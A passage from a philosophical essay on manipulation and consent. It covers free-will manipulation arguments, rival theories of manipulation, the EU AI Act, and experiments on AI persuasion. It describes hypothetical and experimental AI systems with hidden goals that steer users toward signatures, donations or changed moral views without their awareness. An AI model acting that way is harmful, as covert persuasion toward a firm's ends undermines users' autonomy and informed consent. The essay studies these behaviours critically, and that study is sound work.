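The later experiments changed one detail at a time. Whether a person or an animal dropped the nut made no significant difference to the businessman's rating, nor did whether the person dropped it on purpose or foresaw that the businessman would jump. Ratings were slightly lower when the person wanted the businessman to jump than when the person only foresaw it (4.53 against 4.93). When the businessman meant to kill Cedric, ratings were also lower if the tourist wanted Cedric dead (4.87 against 5.44). The largest drop came when the tourist used the drug instead of a splash of hot coffee to get the businessman to kill (3.63 against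 5.42). Among the businessmen who meant to kill, only the drugged ones had an average rating below the midpoint of the scale.

Murray and Lombrozo call the drug's effect "bypassing." They think it undermines the manipulation argument, because people clearly excuse a manipulated killer only when someone has bypassed his reasoning, and determinism doesn't bypass anyone's reasoning. Pereboom could answer that he designed the later versions of Plum's story to leave his reasoning intact. But if people hesitate to excuse Plum in those versions, Pereboom has less evidence for his opening premise.

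Murray and Lombrozo also found that in several experiments people held the tourist less responsible if the businessman, too, wanted Cedric dead. The businessman can't have caused the tourist to drop anything, so some of the reduction may occur whenever two people intend the same result, whether or not one manipulates the other. Only bypassing reduced the manipulated person's responsibility by significantly more than the manipulated person's state of mind reduced the manipulator's. This fits Phillips and Shaw's evidence that people don't simply divide a fixed amount of blame between manipulator and manipulated.

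The pigeon is also a poor stand-in for Pereboom's force field, because it scalds the businessman instead of making him want to kill. A 2013 study by Feltz comes closer. According to Murray and Lombrozo, he tested Pereboom's four cases and found that people judged responsibility differently in each. People excused the agent significantly less when a brain tumour took the neuroscientists' place than when another person manipulated him. This is evidence against Pereboom's claim that we would excuse Plum just as readily if nobody had planned his states.

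Sripada, in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* (2012), asked why people regard victims of indoctrination as unfree. Incompatibilists think it is because the victim lacks ultimate control over what he does, while many compatibilists think it is because manipulation damages his mind or will. In Sripada's story, an evil scientist manipulates a man into killing a woman, and in the comparison version the scientist never carries out his plan. Sripada found that people's judgments depended on whether they thought the man's capacities were impaired, as compatibilists would expect. Murray and Lombrozo add that the judgments also depended on whether people thought the killing reflected who the man really was, and whether they thought the scientist had distorted the information available to him. Sripada's conclusion rests on a statistical analysis of which judgments lead to which. Björnsson, in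 *Outsourcing the Deep Self*, notes that critics have called Sripada's use of such methods in related work flawed.

Studies like these can show why people excuse Plum. If they excuse him largely because somebody else planned the murder, their reaction gives little support to a conclusion about people whose actions nobody else planned.

The studies can't show that a plan *ought* to matter. Pereboom could say that once people have someone to blame, they stop thinking about the other causes. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, add that intuitions may vary between times and places, and that untrained participants may not be reliable guides if manipulation is a technical concept. The stories described here are about killings, and people might think differently about giving permission.

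### Does a trained system intend anything?

It isn't clear whether Mara's assistant had a plan. Jongepier and Klenk report that philosophers almost always take manipulation to require intention. Marcia Baron supports this view by pointing out that it sounds odd to apologise for manipulating someone while saying that you didn't mean to and didn't realise you were doing it. This suggests that people can't manipulate one another by accident. Robert Noggle adds that the manipulator must intend his victim to break some norm for belief, desire or emotion.

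If manipulation requires intention and software has none, the assistant doesn't manipulate Mara, but the firm may still be manipulating her through it. Jongepier and Klenk give the example of real-time profiling, which could make a human manipulator's influence more powerful.

Other philosophers, such as Kate Manne, think people can manipulate each other unwittingly. For example, a mother might sigh whenever her son mentions a job abroad, without noticing that she does it or that he has stopped mentioning jobs. If this counts as manipulation, we can't clear the assistant just by showing that it had no intentions. One could also say that software manipulates people in a looser sense, as a chess program "threatens" a queen. That may be a fair description, but we would still have to decide whether to object to the software as we would to a scheming friend.

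In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022), Michael Klenk says he thinks manipulation is a kind of negligence. In his view, a manipulator chooses a way of influencing someone because it will work, not because it will help her see her reasons. Klenk compares this to bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. Unlike a liar, who wants you to believe something false, a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. When Iago persuades Othello that Desdemona, Othello's wife, has been unfaithful, Iago cares only about getting Othello to act as he wants.

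This describes the assistant rather well. If training favours whatever leads to signatures, the assistant may keep telling a story about a patient even if it doesn't help Mara understand what she is agreeing to. But we usually call someone negligent only if they could have taken more care. It is unclear whether software could, so the charge may fit the firm better.

Klenk avoids this difficulty by asking what it is to *be* manipulated. He argues that someone's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. Othello's rage would still be the result of manipulation if Iago were a cyborg. If a bad dream had made Othello suspicious, his story would still be tragic, but he would not have been manipulated. On this view, people can be manipulated by technology that intends nothing, but not by a chance event that does them no injustice.

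Klenk's account explains why Mara might have a complaint even if the assistant has no mind. It is less helpful for deciding whether her consent is valid. On his account, we must know whether the assistant's influence was unjust before we can know whether she was manipulated, but many people would say the influence was unjust because it was manipulative.

The simplest answer is that the firm intended the influence. It trained the assistant to obtain signatures, and Mara signed. The firm could intend that result without anyone there choosing the stories about patients.

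This answer works less well if the firm gave the assistant a vaguer goal. Suppose the firm rewards it only for raising revenue. Training then reinforces months of talk about medical research, because such talk leads people to sign licences that bring in money. Nobody at the firm planned this, though it becomes harder to call the signatures unintended once someone notices the pattern and leaves the assistant running. Before anyone notices, whether Mara's consent is engineered depends on whether training can make a system give reasons *in order to* obtain a signature when nobody intended it to seek signatures.

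### Control without intention

On the invented figures, Mara would sign in 95 of the 100 variations with the assistant and in 20 without it, so in at least 75 she would sign only because of the assistant. These figures could be the same whether the firm trained the assistant on signatures or on revenue. If she worried about insurers, the assistant would find something to reassure her, and if she got bored, it would wait a week. It could keep steering her towards a signature without intending to, just as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature without wanting anything. An investigator could test for such steering by changing the circumstances and seeing how often people sign, without first deciding whether software has a mind.

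Control of this kind could matter to consent because a person's doubts should be able to lead her to refuse. Ordinary influences often allow this. A leaflet can't answer her objections, and a friend promoting a cause usually gives up eventually. An assistant that responds to every doubt leaves her with fewer that could lead her to refuse.

The same goes for Beth. She had the same conversations with her lonely neighbour as with the dean's companion. But if she had begun to resist, the neighbour might well have changed the subject, while the companion would have tried another approach. This difference doesn't depend on what anyone intended, though the dean's plan explains why it exists.

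One might object that only what actually happened should count. In Frankfurt's example, Jones is plausibly responsible for shooting Smith because Black, though ready to step in, never did. Mara's assistant, unlike Black, did exert influence, over six months. Even so, her actual life might be one of the 20 variations in which she would have signed anyway. If so, the assistant's readiness to overcome her doubts would have made no difference to whether she signed, much as Black's readiness to step in made no difference to what Jones did.

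Adaptive influence is not always bad. A good doctor whose patient needs an urgent operation will try one explanation after another until the patient understands, and might get consent in 95 cases out of 100, just as a system trained only to get signatures might. But suppose the operation would do more harm than good in 30 of those 100 cases. The doctor would stop recommending it to those patients, and few of them would agree to it, while the system would go on persuading them.

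## Can true and relevant reasons be used to manipulate someone?

A conscientious doctor and a system trained only to get signatures could tell a patient exactly the same true things. Either way, she would decide by thinking about what she had heard. Professor Plum and Beth did not have that chance, because their manipulators intervened directly in their brains. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, lists manipulation, coercion and rational persuasion as different ways of influencing what people do. Giving someone a true reason that bears on her decision looks like rational persuasion, so it is not obvious how it could also be manipulation.

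### Changing only what someone knows

Todd Long argues in *Epistemic Conditions for Moral Responsibility and Information Manipulation* that a person who reasons from information someone else has manipulated can be morally responsible for what she does as a result, even if she would have acted differently without the manipulation.

Suppose a school governor has to close one of two after-school clubs. The head teacher wants to be rid of the chess club, so he passes on only the complaints about chess and the praise for drama. The governor reads these carefully, weighs them by her own standards and closes the chess club. With the full file, she would have closed the drama club. On Long's view, the head teacher's selection doesn't by itself stop her from being responsible for the decision. He affected which reasons she had in front of her, but didn't alter her values or her reasoning.

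Long first defended his claim in 2004, focusing on the metaphysical conditions for responsibility, such as the kind of control a person needs over her actions. The later paper is about the epistemic conditions, or what a person has to know or have reason to believe. Most doubts about the governor will be about these. If she had no reason to suspect the head teacher, she may be responsible for closing a club without being to blame for closing the wrong one. If she knew that he couldn't stand chess, she should have asked for the rest of the file.

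Mara's first few weeks with the assistant resemble the governor's afternoon, because it mostly changed what she knew about medical research. By the sixth month her values had changed too, so Long's conclusion no longer clearly applies to her.

Long's 2014 chapter on the subject appeared in a collection on manipulation edited by Christian Coons and Michael Weber. The editors left out the free-will cases almost entirely because they doubted that these were manipulation and thought them "more closely related to assault or invasion". Harrison (2015) objects in *Manipulation*, a review of the book, that it would seem natural to call someone who designed a person from the start a puppeteer, even if the designer left the person's reasoning intact, did her no harm, told her everything and sincerely believed that the result was good. If Harrison is right, a definition that philosophers developed for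 guilt trips and sales pitches may not fit the goddess Diana's design of Ernie, and a verdict about a salesman won't automatically apply to Ernie's case.

### Greta and the mast

Suppose a phone company wants to put a mast on Greta's field and sends Colin, who calls himself a land adviser, to get her signature. Greta knows the company sent him, but she doesn't know that he earns a fee for every signature or that he chooses what to say based on what has worked on other landowners.

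Over four visits, Colin tells Greta that the rent would pay for a new roof and that the mast would give the village a phone signal. He also tells her about an ambulance crew who got lost last winter because they couldn't ring for directions. All of this is true and relevant to her decision. He saves the ambulance story for the second visit, after learning that her husband died of a heart attack, because he expects it to work. If something else had been more likely to work, he would have talked about that instead. Greta reads the lease, thinks about it for a week and signs.

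Philosophers who define manipulation disagree about whether Colin manipulates Greta, partly because some look for the fault in her thinking and others look for it in his.

### What was hidden from her?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation describes an influential definition by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019). They say manipulation is hidden influence, meaning influence that a person isn't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of.

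Colin didn't hide what he said. Greta could repeat the ambulance story to her daughter, and probably did. But she couldn't easily have found out why he told her that story on that day. The definition leaves open whether Colin's method of choosing stories is part of the influence. If it is, he manipulated her, and if only the stories count, he didn't.

Alan Strudler offers a more precise test. He thinks someone manipulates a person if he changes her behaviour through a chain of events that works only because she is unaware of it. We can ask what Greta would have done if Colin had explained his method. His secrecy made a difference if she would have told him to leave, but not if she would have laughed and said that the ambulance still got lost. A company could try this on a sample of its customers by telling them how its assistant picks its stories and counting how many still sign.

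But manipulation can also happen in the open. People who nag others or make them feel guilty usually make it plain what they want. In *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, Gorin imagines that Wilson, a recovering alcoholic, is competing with Adams for a promotion. Adams drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and vividly describes whatever is good about drinking. He doesn't hide his aim. After a stressful event she gives in, her work suffers, and she loses the promotion. Adams can do all this without telling her anything false. If this is manipulation, then Mara's firm wouldn't clear itself of manipulation merely by announcing what it had trained the assistant to do.

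### Reasons he would have given anyway

Gorin thinks that manipulation is influence that fails to track reasons. His examples show how a person can manipulate someone by telling the truth. In one, David and Jack are both interested in Susan, who is Catholic, and David knows that Jack prefers to date other Catholics. David has seen Susan going into a synagogue to discuss a charity event. He tells Jack that he saw her there, so that Jack will conclude that she is Jewish and lose interest.

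Another of Gorin's examples is closer to Colin's case. Carlos tells his boss, Lucinda, that her reorganisation of the company was brilliant. He believes it, but he would have said the same if he had thought it was a disaster, because he has had a bad performance review and wants her to like him. Lucinda gains no false beliefs about her work, only about why Carlos is praising it. Gorin suggests that people should follow a "Transparency Norm", which forbids them to hide their intentions from someone when those intentions are relevant to that person's plans or interests.

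According to Harrison's summary of Gorin's 2014 chapter, a manipulator either uses means that don't track reasons or tries to get someone to do something the manipulator doesn't believe there is reason to do. In rational persuasion, the speaker offers reasons that he thinks support an action, and the listener acts on them. Colin offers Greta real reasons, but he offers them because they sell leases. On this account, he seems to manipulate her even if the lease is a good deal and she signs for excellent reasons. Klenk's idea that a manipulator is negligent about reasons suggests the same conclusion.

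Gorin's account also helps to explain why the doctor is better than the system: her advice follows the patient's reasons as they change.

The account explains less about Greta. Suppose the company had sent Ines, who cares a great deal about rural phone coverage. Ines tells Greta the same things on the same days, because she thinks they are the best reasons for having a mast. Greta thinks the same thoughts and signs the same lease. Colin manipulates her and Ines doesn't, but it is hard to see why Greta's permission should be worth less when she gives it to Colin. One answer is that Ines would have warned her if the lease had been a bad one. Greta lacked that protection with Colin, although she turned out not to need it.

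It is also unclear which reasons an influence has to track. The encyclopedia entry notes that people distinguish moral reasons from prudential ones, and the reasons a person has from those she thinks she has. For example, Colin might give Greta faultless advice about her income, a prudential reason, but never mention that the mast will spoil her neighbour's view, a moral one.

### Did she make a mistake?

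According to Robert Noggle's 2025 theory, manipulators influence people by getting them to make mistakes. The mistake may be a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or an excessive fear, or an akratic choice, which is a choice against one's own better judgment. The theory therefore covers both trickery and pressure, because someone who gives in to nagging may know that she shouldn't.

In a 1996 article, Noggle included misplaced attention among the faults that a manipulator can produce. So if the ambulance story made Greta forget about the lorries that would cross her field, Colin may have manipulated her without saying anything untrue. If she gave the story the weight it deserved, he didn't manipulate her, however cynical he was.

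Philosophers who hold views of this kind disagree about what counts as a fault. Noggle, in his 1996 article, and Claudia Mills hold that it depends on what the manipulator thinks, while Jason Hanna holds that it depends on what is really faulty. Colin has never wondered how much weight the ambulance deserves, so if his own opinion is the standard, he escapes the charge of manipulation because he doesn't have one. That seems far too easy, and Hanna's standard avoids the problem.

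But even an objective standard is hard to apply to a change in values like Mara's. Well-informed people disagree widely on how to balance medical research against privacy, and neither her old balance nor her new one was clearly a mistake. The encyclopedia entry raises another doubt. People often experience manipulation as a violation, and merely being led into an error may not explain this.

Massimo Renzo's 2025 account fits a talking system better, because he thinks manipulators exploit reasoning rather than bypass it. On his account, a manipulator intentionally interferes with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. Her ability to reason has to keep working throughout, since the manipulator's plan depends on it. A recruiter who answers a student's questions one after another could manipulate her in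 this way, even though nobody has bypassed anything on the narrow reading of Mele's condition.

Renzo considers this a special way of using someone merely as a means, because the manipulator uses her ability to run her own life for his ends. Renzo thinks this happens even when the manipulator wants to help her reach her own goal. The manipulator then aims at her happiness but doesn't leave her free to choose whether or how to pursue it.

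Colin's plan depends on Greta's reasoning, but it is less clear that her reasoning falls short. If the rent and the phone signal are good reasons to sign, and she signs because of them, Colin has used her reasoning without impairing it, and Renzo's definition doesn't seem to apply. Suppose instead that Colin knows a hill would keep the signal from reaching the lane where the ambulance got lost. Then he has arranged for Greta to sign partly for a bad reason. But in that case the ambulance story, though true, isn't the reason to sign that it appears to be.

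So neither Noggle nor Renzo gives a clear objection to a manipulator who uses good reasons well. One could reply that there is nothing to object to, but Greta might be angry to learn that Colin had brought up the ambulance because of how her husband died, even if she was still glad about the roof.

### Somewhat manipulated

Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that no strict definition of manipulation will work. He thinks we call an influence manipulative when it makes sense to picture one person operating another like a machine. Whether it does depends on several features, including getting into the person's head, exploiting her psychological weaknesses, hiding what one is doing, affecting her in ways she doesn't want, departing from what people would expect in the situation, and intending to operate her like a machine. Most of these features come in degrees and none is essential, and no sharp line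 separates manipulative influence from other kinds.

On this view, Colin is somewhat manipulative. He works out how Greta thinks, uses her grief, and conceals his method. But she is pleased with the result, and most people expect a company's representative to push the company's offer. Mara's assistant would probably count as more manipulative. It has interacted with her for longer than Colin has with Greta, she had less reason to expect a sales campaign from it, and six months earlier she might not have wanted to change in this way.

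Most people would find this a sensible description of both cases, but it is hard to use to decide whether someone has consented, because the company either has permission to build on Greta's field or it doesn't. A line can be drawn on a sliding scale, as the law does when it sets an age for signing contracts, but Cohen's features don't determine where the line should go. He also denies that manipulation is typically bad, since people use mild forms of it to put a nervous guest at ease or smooth over a misunderstanding. So even if we were confident that Colin was rather manipulative, we still wouldn't know whether Greta had any complaint.

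### What he leaves out

Now suppose Colin knows of a house in the next valley that took two years to sell after a mast went up beside it. He is sure the damp put buyers off, but he suspects Greta would blame the mast, so he doesn't mention the house.

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, discusses omissions of this kind. His example is a conversation about abortion between Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, and Bob. Anna knows some facts about fetal development that would make Bob wary of her position. She accepts the facts but thinks they would mislead him, and so she keeps them to herself. Breakey calls this rational manipulation, and defines it by five conditions:

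1. The persuader aims to persuade someone of a claim.
2. She believes that the claim is true and that there are good grounds for it.
3. She knows of accurate information that the other person might take as important evidence against it.
4. She deliberately leaves this information out, because she is worried that it would mislead him.
5. He has no compelling reason to expect her to leave it out.

Breakey thinks that Anna wrongs Bob. People should try to change one another's minds only in ways that the other person accepts or could be expected to accept. Bob presumably wants to base his decision on everything *he* would consider relevant. Anna's arguments persuade him partly because she seems to be telling him all of it, so her method wouldn't work if she told him about it. Breakey adds that she fails to respect Bob's ability to think for himself and govern his own life.

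Breakey is concerned with consent to a way of arguing. Greta might have agreed to the mast without ever agreeing to let Colin argue with her in this way. Breakey's argument supports a complaint against Colin, but we would need a further argument to show that the complaint invalidates the lease.

Breakey doesn't require anyone to mention everything. A persuader with ten minutes may lead with her best points and leave out the objections, as long as she does so to save time. She may not hide an awkward fact in the small print. Lack of time is a weaker excuse when conversations are long or repeated. Colin might be able to use it on his first visit but hardly on his fourth, and an assistant that talks to Mara every day for six months can't use it at all.

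The condition about expectations exempts many ordinary persuaders. Jurors know that the rules of evidence keep some facts from them. People expect politicians and salespeople to argue for one side, and nobody expects a science teacher to present the case for a conspiracy theory. Greta knows that Colin works for the phone company, so she has some reason to be on her guard, though "land adviser" suggests someone more neutral. Breakey thinks people can commit rational manipulation when their role is ambiguous in this way. Mara is in a worse position than Greta if the assistant that brings up medical research also helps her with her tax return and her mother's birthday.

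Colin may not be a rational manipulator in Breakey's sense, because the definition covers only people who believe the conclusion they argue for. He believes what he says about the damp, but he has no opinion about whether Greta ought to sign. It would be absurd if this indifference made his silence more acceptable than Anna's. Breakey avoids that conclusion by saying that arguments outside his definition may be just as morally wrong, perhaps for the same reasons.

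### The case for Colin

Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that our duties not to manipulate or deceive one another have "relatively little to do with the value of autonomy". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry presents her argument in two parts.

Buss points out that a manipulator usually needs his victim to make a choice. Colin can't put up the mast by himself, so he has to bring Greta to a decision. She weighs the rent against the lorries and signs. He hasn't removed any of her options, and she could have sent him away. Buss argues that manipulation doesn't undermine Greta's autonomy if it leaves her choice in place. The entry notes that Long's 2014 chapter contains a similar argument.

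Buss also denies that an autonomous person would rationally reject all manipulation. People manipulate one another constantly, often harmlessly and sometimes to everyone's benefit. Her main example is romantic love. A man courting someone may hide how nervous he is and wait for a good evening to say what he feels. Few people would want a courtship without any of this, and some might doubt that such a courtship could succeed.

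If choosing true statements because they will work is manipulation, then almost all persuasion is manipulation. A chemistry teacher begins the year with explosions because a lesson on measuring acids would bore half the class. A friend who thinks you should leave your job brings it up on Sunday evening, when you are dreading the morning. Anti-smoking campaigners show pictures of diseased lungs to people who already know the risks, which is not obviously manipulative, according to the encyclopedia entry. None of these people could say everything, and whatever they said first would have some effect.

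Some influence that seems manipulative may even help a person keep to her own decision. In one of the entry's examples, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. Another method would have been better, but he seems to be supporting her autonomy. Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy could reply that he undermines hers briefly to protect it in the long run.

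Buss's critics can answer that autonomy requires more than making a choice. A person with false beliefs may choose freely among the options she sees and still not get what she wants. Gorin quotes Buss herself as saying that manipulation can prevent someone from governing herself with "an accurate understanding of her situation". The disagreement may therefore be partly about whether to call this a loss of autonomy. Critics can also say that the manipulation people welcome in a courtship isn't the wrongful kind, though they then have to explain how to tell the two apart.

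The reply about false beliefs works well for Jack, who thinks that Susan is Jewish, but less well for Greta, who understands the lease and the village and could be mistaken only about Colin.

Buss seems to be right that Greta makes a choice, but that doesn't settle whether she gave valid permission. A patient who agrees to an operation because her surgeon lied to her also makes a choice, and her consent is still defective. The comparison with teachers and friends is a stronger defence of Colin, because it shows that selecting true reasons for their effect isn't enough to make him a manipulator.

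Colin might also differ from teachers and campaigners in two other ways. First, a good teacher stops pushing chemistry once it is clear that a pupil would be happier doing something else, while Colin keeps going as long as he might get a signature. Second, the teacher is one influence among many. Her pupil has other teachers who are just as keen on history or French, and campaigners have opponents who will gladly mention whatever they leave out. Greta had a week to herself and a daughter she could ring. What a persuader chooses to leave out matters more when a person hears less from anyone else, and Mara's assistant talked to her every day.

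### What the European Union prohibits

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 has banned some forms of manipulation by AI systems. Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that use subliminal techniques, which work beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The article doesn't define "manipulative", so applying it to a system that tells only the truth will raise the same disagreements as the case of Colin.

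Using such a technique breaks the rule only if it also has the aim or effect of materially distorting how people behave, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

Each of these requirements would be hard to establish in Mara's case. She had a good deal of accurate information when she made her decision, and a broad data licence may never do her any harm that a court would call significant. The invented figures from earlier would be good evidence that the assistant changed her decision, but a real regulator wouldn't have them. It would need to find out how much such a system can change people's decisions.

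## How far can AI systems change what people believe and value?

Experiments can now provide some of the evidence a regulator would need. Since 2024, researchers have had tens of thousands of people talk to AI systems and measured what changed afterwards. They have mostly measured opinions, which a survey can record in a few seconds, but Mara's case involves more than an opinion.

Over six months, the assistant might have changed what Mara believes, for example about whether shared records speed up cancer research. It might have got her to sign one form, or changed what she will care about for years. It might also have changed how she makes decisions, if she now asks the assistant about things she used to think through alone. Any of these can happen without the others. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) describe preferences as layered, from passing wants through practical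 goals and long-term commitments to broad values. Mara could sign a licence because of a passing want and keep all the values she started with.

### Fifteen minutes of argument

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

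The persuasive AI systems moved opinions about 13 points further than the neutral chat. The human persuaders did worse, although they included debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
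|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching showed the debaters what the AI would have written at each point in their old conversations. They improved by about a point, which could easily be due to chance.

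The AI lost its lead when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to the debaters' length and pace. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each one, while the AI had produced 294 words almost instantly. Under these limits, the AI did exactly as well as the coached debaters, so its lead plainly had not come from greater charm than the world champion debaters had. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, human and machine, those that made more such claims changed more minds. The slowdown changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so we can't tell which mattered most.

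*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports an earlier experiment that found no such lead. Its 5,198 participants either watched a video of a human advocate for immigration or chatted with an AI system that argued the same side, and the two changed attitudes by indistinguishable amounts. The experiment used an older model and covered one topic, but it also let participants see and hear the human advocate, which wasn't possible with the debaters. So far, AI's advantage over experts has been shown only in typed conversation.

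### More claims, fewer of them true

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, examined what makes these systems persuasive. The study involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. A model shifted opinions by 8.3 points on average when told simply to be as persuasive as it could, and by 10.6 when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Instructions to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral outlook worked less well.

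Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. This is surprising, because Mara's assistant seems dangerous partly because it has so much information about her. But the models in this study had only a participant's starting opinion, her reasons for it, and some facts such as her age and politics, which is much less than six months of daily conversation would reveal.

The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims, using another AI system whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. The system rated 81 per cent of them as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive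 combination of model, training and instructions produced a shift of 15.9 points, with almost 30 per cent of the claims inaccurate.

The false claims don't seem to be why people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce many facts quickly may get more of them wrong. Listeners were also bad at noticing inaccuracy. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had made things up.

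So Mara's assistant could plausibly change her opinions without telling her anything false. If true claims persuade about as well as false ones, a firm that limited its assistant to true claims might lose little persuasive power, as long as the assistant had enough of them to use.

### Signatures and donations

A firm that wants a signature may not need to change anyone's opinion first. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI systems talk to people for about seven minutes about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. Signing therefore meant consenting, in a small way, to the use of personal data, which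 is about as close as any of these experiments came to Mara's licence.

People who had talked to the persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted about something neutral. In a second experiment, which used different persuasion strategies, the difference was 19.7 points. These effects are much smaller than the 75-point increase in the invented example of Mara, but they came from a few minutes of conversation with an unfamiliar AI.

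The researchers found no correlation between a strategy's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing, but they compared only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a modest one. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting people to sign. It still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the model mix several techniques, such as arousing emotion, planning the next step and building up from small commitments.

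They also found that the conversations changed opinions mainly among people who didn't yet support the cause, and produced signatures mainly among people who already did. A firm that applied this finding would look for people who already liked medical research but had never acted on it, rather than spend six months giving Mara new values. Those people's consent would rest on values that nobody had planted.

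The fourth experiment with human experts used real money. An AI system and 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised over £800,000. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7p, and talking to the AI raised it by about 21p. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the stakes were tiny, and people who give away part of a bonus they have just received might be much more careful about sharing their medical records.

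Developers have begun to run tests like these on their own products. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The participants considered a question about public policy, finance or health, either in conversation with the model or by reading cards that also favoured one side. Afterwards they could commit to an action and back their view with money. Some versions of the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques. Others had the hidden goal but were instructed not to deceive anyone, much like Mara's assistant.

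The model could change both beliefs and behaviour, though how much varied by subject and country. How often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much it influenced people. A regulator would therefore have to measure a system's influence by looking at what its users did, rather than by counting the manipulative techniques in its conversations.

Akbulut and colleagues also mention experiments on voters in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which Lin and colleagues (2025) found that AI systems persuaded people largely by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

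### What is left months later

In the 2025 study, participants who had talked to GPT-4o kept 36 to 42 per cent of their change of opinion a month later. For the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not detectably different from zero. Participants in the charity experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and those who had talked to the AI no longer gave detectably more than the others.

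One conversation, then, usually has only a small lasting effect. This is less worrying for elections that are months away than for consent, because a persuader can ask for a signature while the effect is strongest, and a data licence stays in force after the opinion behind it has faded. A woman persuaded by a conversation in May to license her records to a firm may return to her old view by Christmas, but the firm will still have the records.

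Mara's assistant could also keep renewing the effect. Nobody in these experiments talked to the same persuasive system every day for months, and Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research. Each conversation might build on the last, or people might tire of the subject. The participants were also paid volunteers who had agreed to a discussion, and outside a survey few people would discuss transport policy with an AI for fifteen minutes. This limits a political campaign using such a system more than it limits an assistant that people already open every morning to plan their day.

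### Has an AI system changed anyone's values?

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest claim in this area, based on a study of 53 young adults in Hong Kong. Participants used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral the act in each scenario was. In one scenario, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. Participants then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four others with a chatbot that avoided moral questions.

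The first chatbot argued against each person's initial judgment of an act, whether it was harsh or lenient. The harsh ratings fell on average from 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the conversation, and to 6.8 two weeks later. The lenient ratings, which came from only 26 people, rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings of the scenarios that people discussed with the neutral chatbot hardly changed.

The chatbot pushed participants towards the middle of the scale unless they had chosen the exact midpoint. People who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one the next time anyway, which could explain the change. The neutral scenarios are a weak check on this because their average rating started near the middle and had little room to move closer. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out, but with so few participants, a larger repetition would be more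 convincing.

The researchers also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, because participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. This doesn't follow, since a person can notice that a chatbot is trying to influence them and still find it no more convincing than the other one.

Even if the result holds up, a student who now thinks slightly less badly of the manager has changed her mind about one case, perhaps because the chatbot mentioned something she hadn't considered. She may care about fairness as much as before. Two weeks is also a short time compared with how long people usually hold their values. Lasting change in values is the part of Mara's story that matters most to the theories of autonomy, but it has the least evidence behind it. None of the studies described here shows an AI system permanently replacing a person's values, as the dean's brainwashers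 replaced Beth's, and none was designed to test whether one could.

There is better evidence that making a choice changes what people want, which could make a small change grow. Kanwal and Tran review decades of research on this effect. After choosing between two things, people often come to value the one they chose more and the other one less, especially if they were unsure to begin with. So part of Mara's satisfaction with her signature may come from having signed. If so, a system that gets her to decide at a good moment could rely on her own response to the decision to change her values further. The same effect follows ordinary choices, such as choosing a sofa, so it can't by itself show that her new values aren't her own. But it is another reason to be careful about treating her later approval as independent evidence that she was right to sign.

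### Asking the assistant what is right

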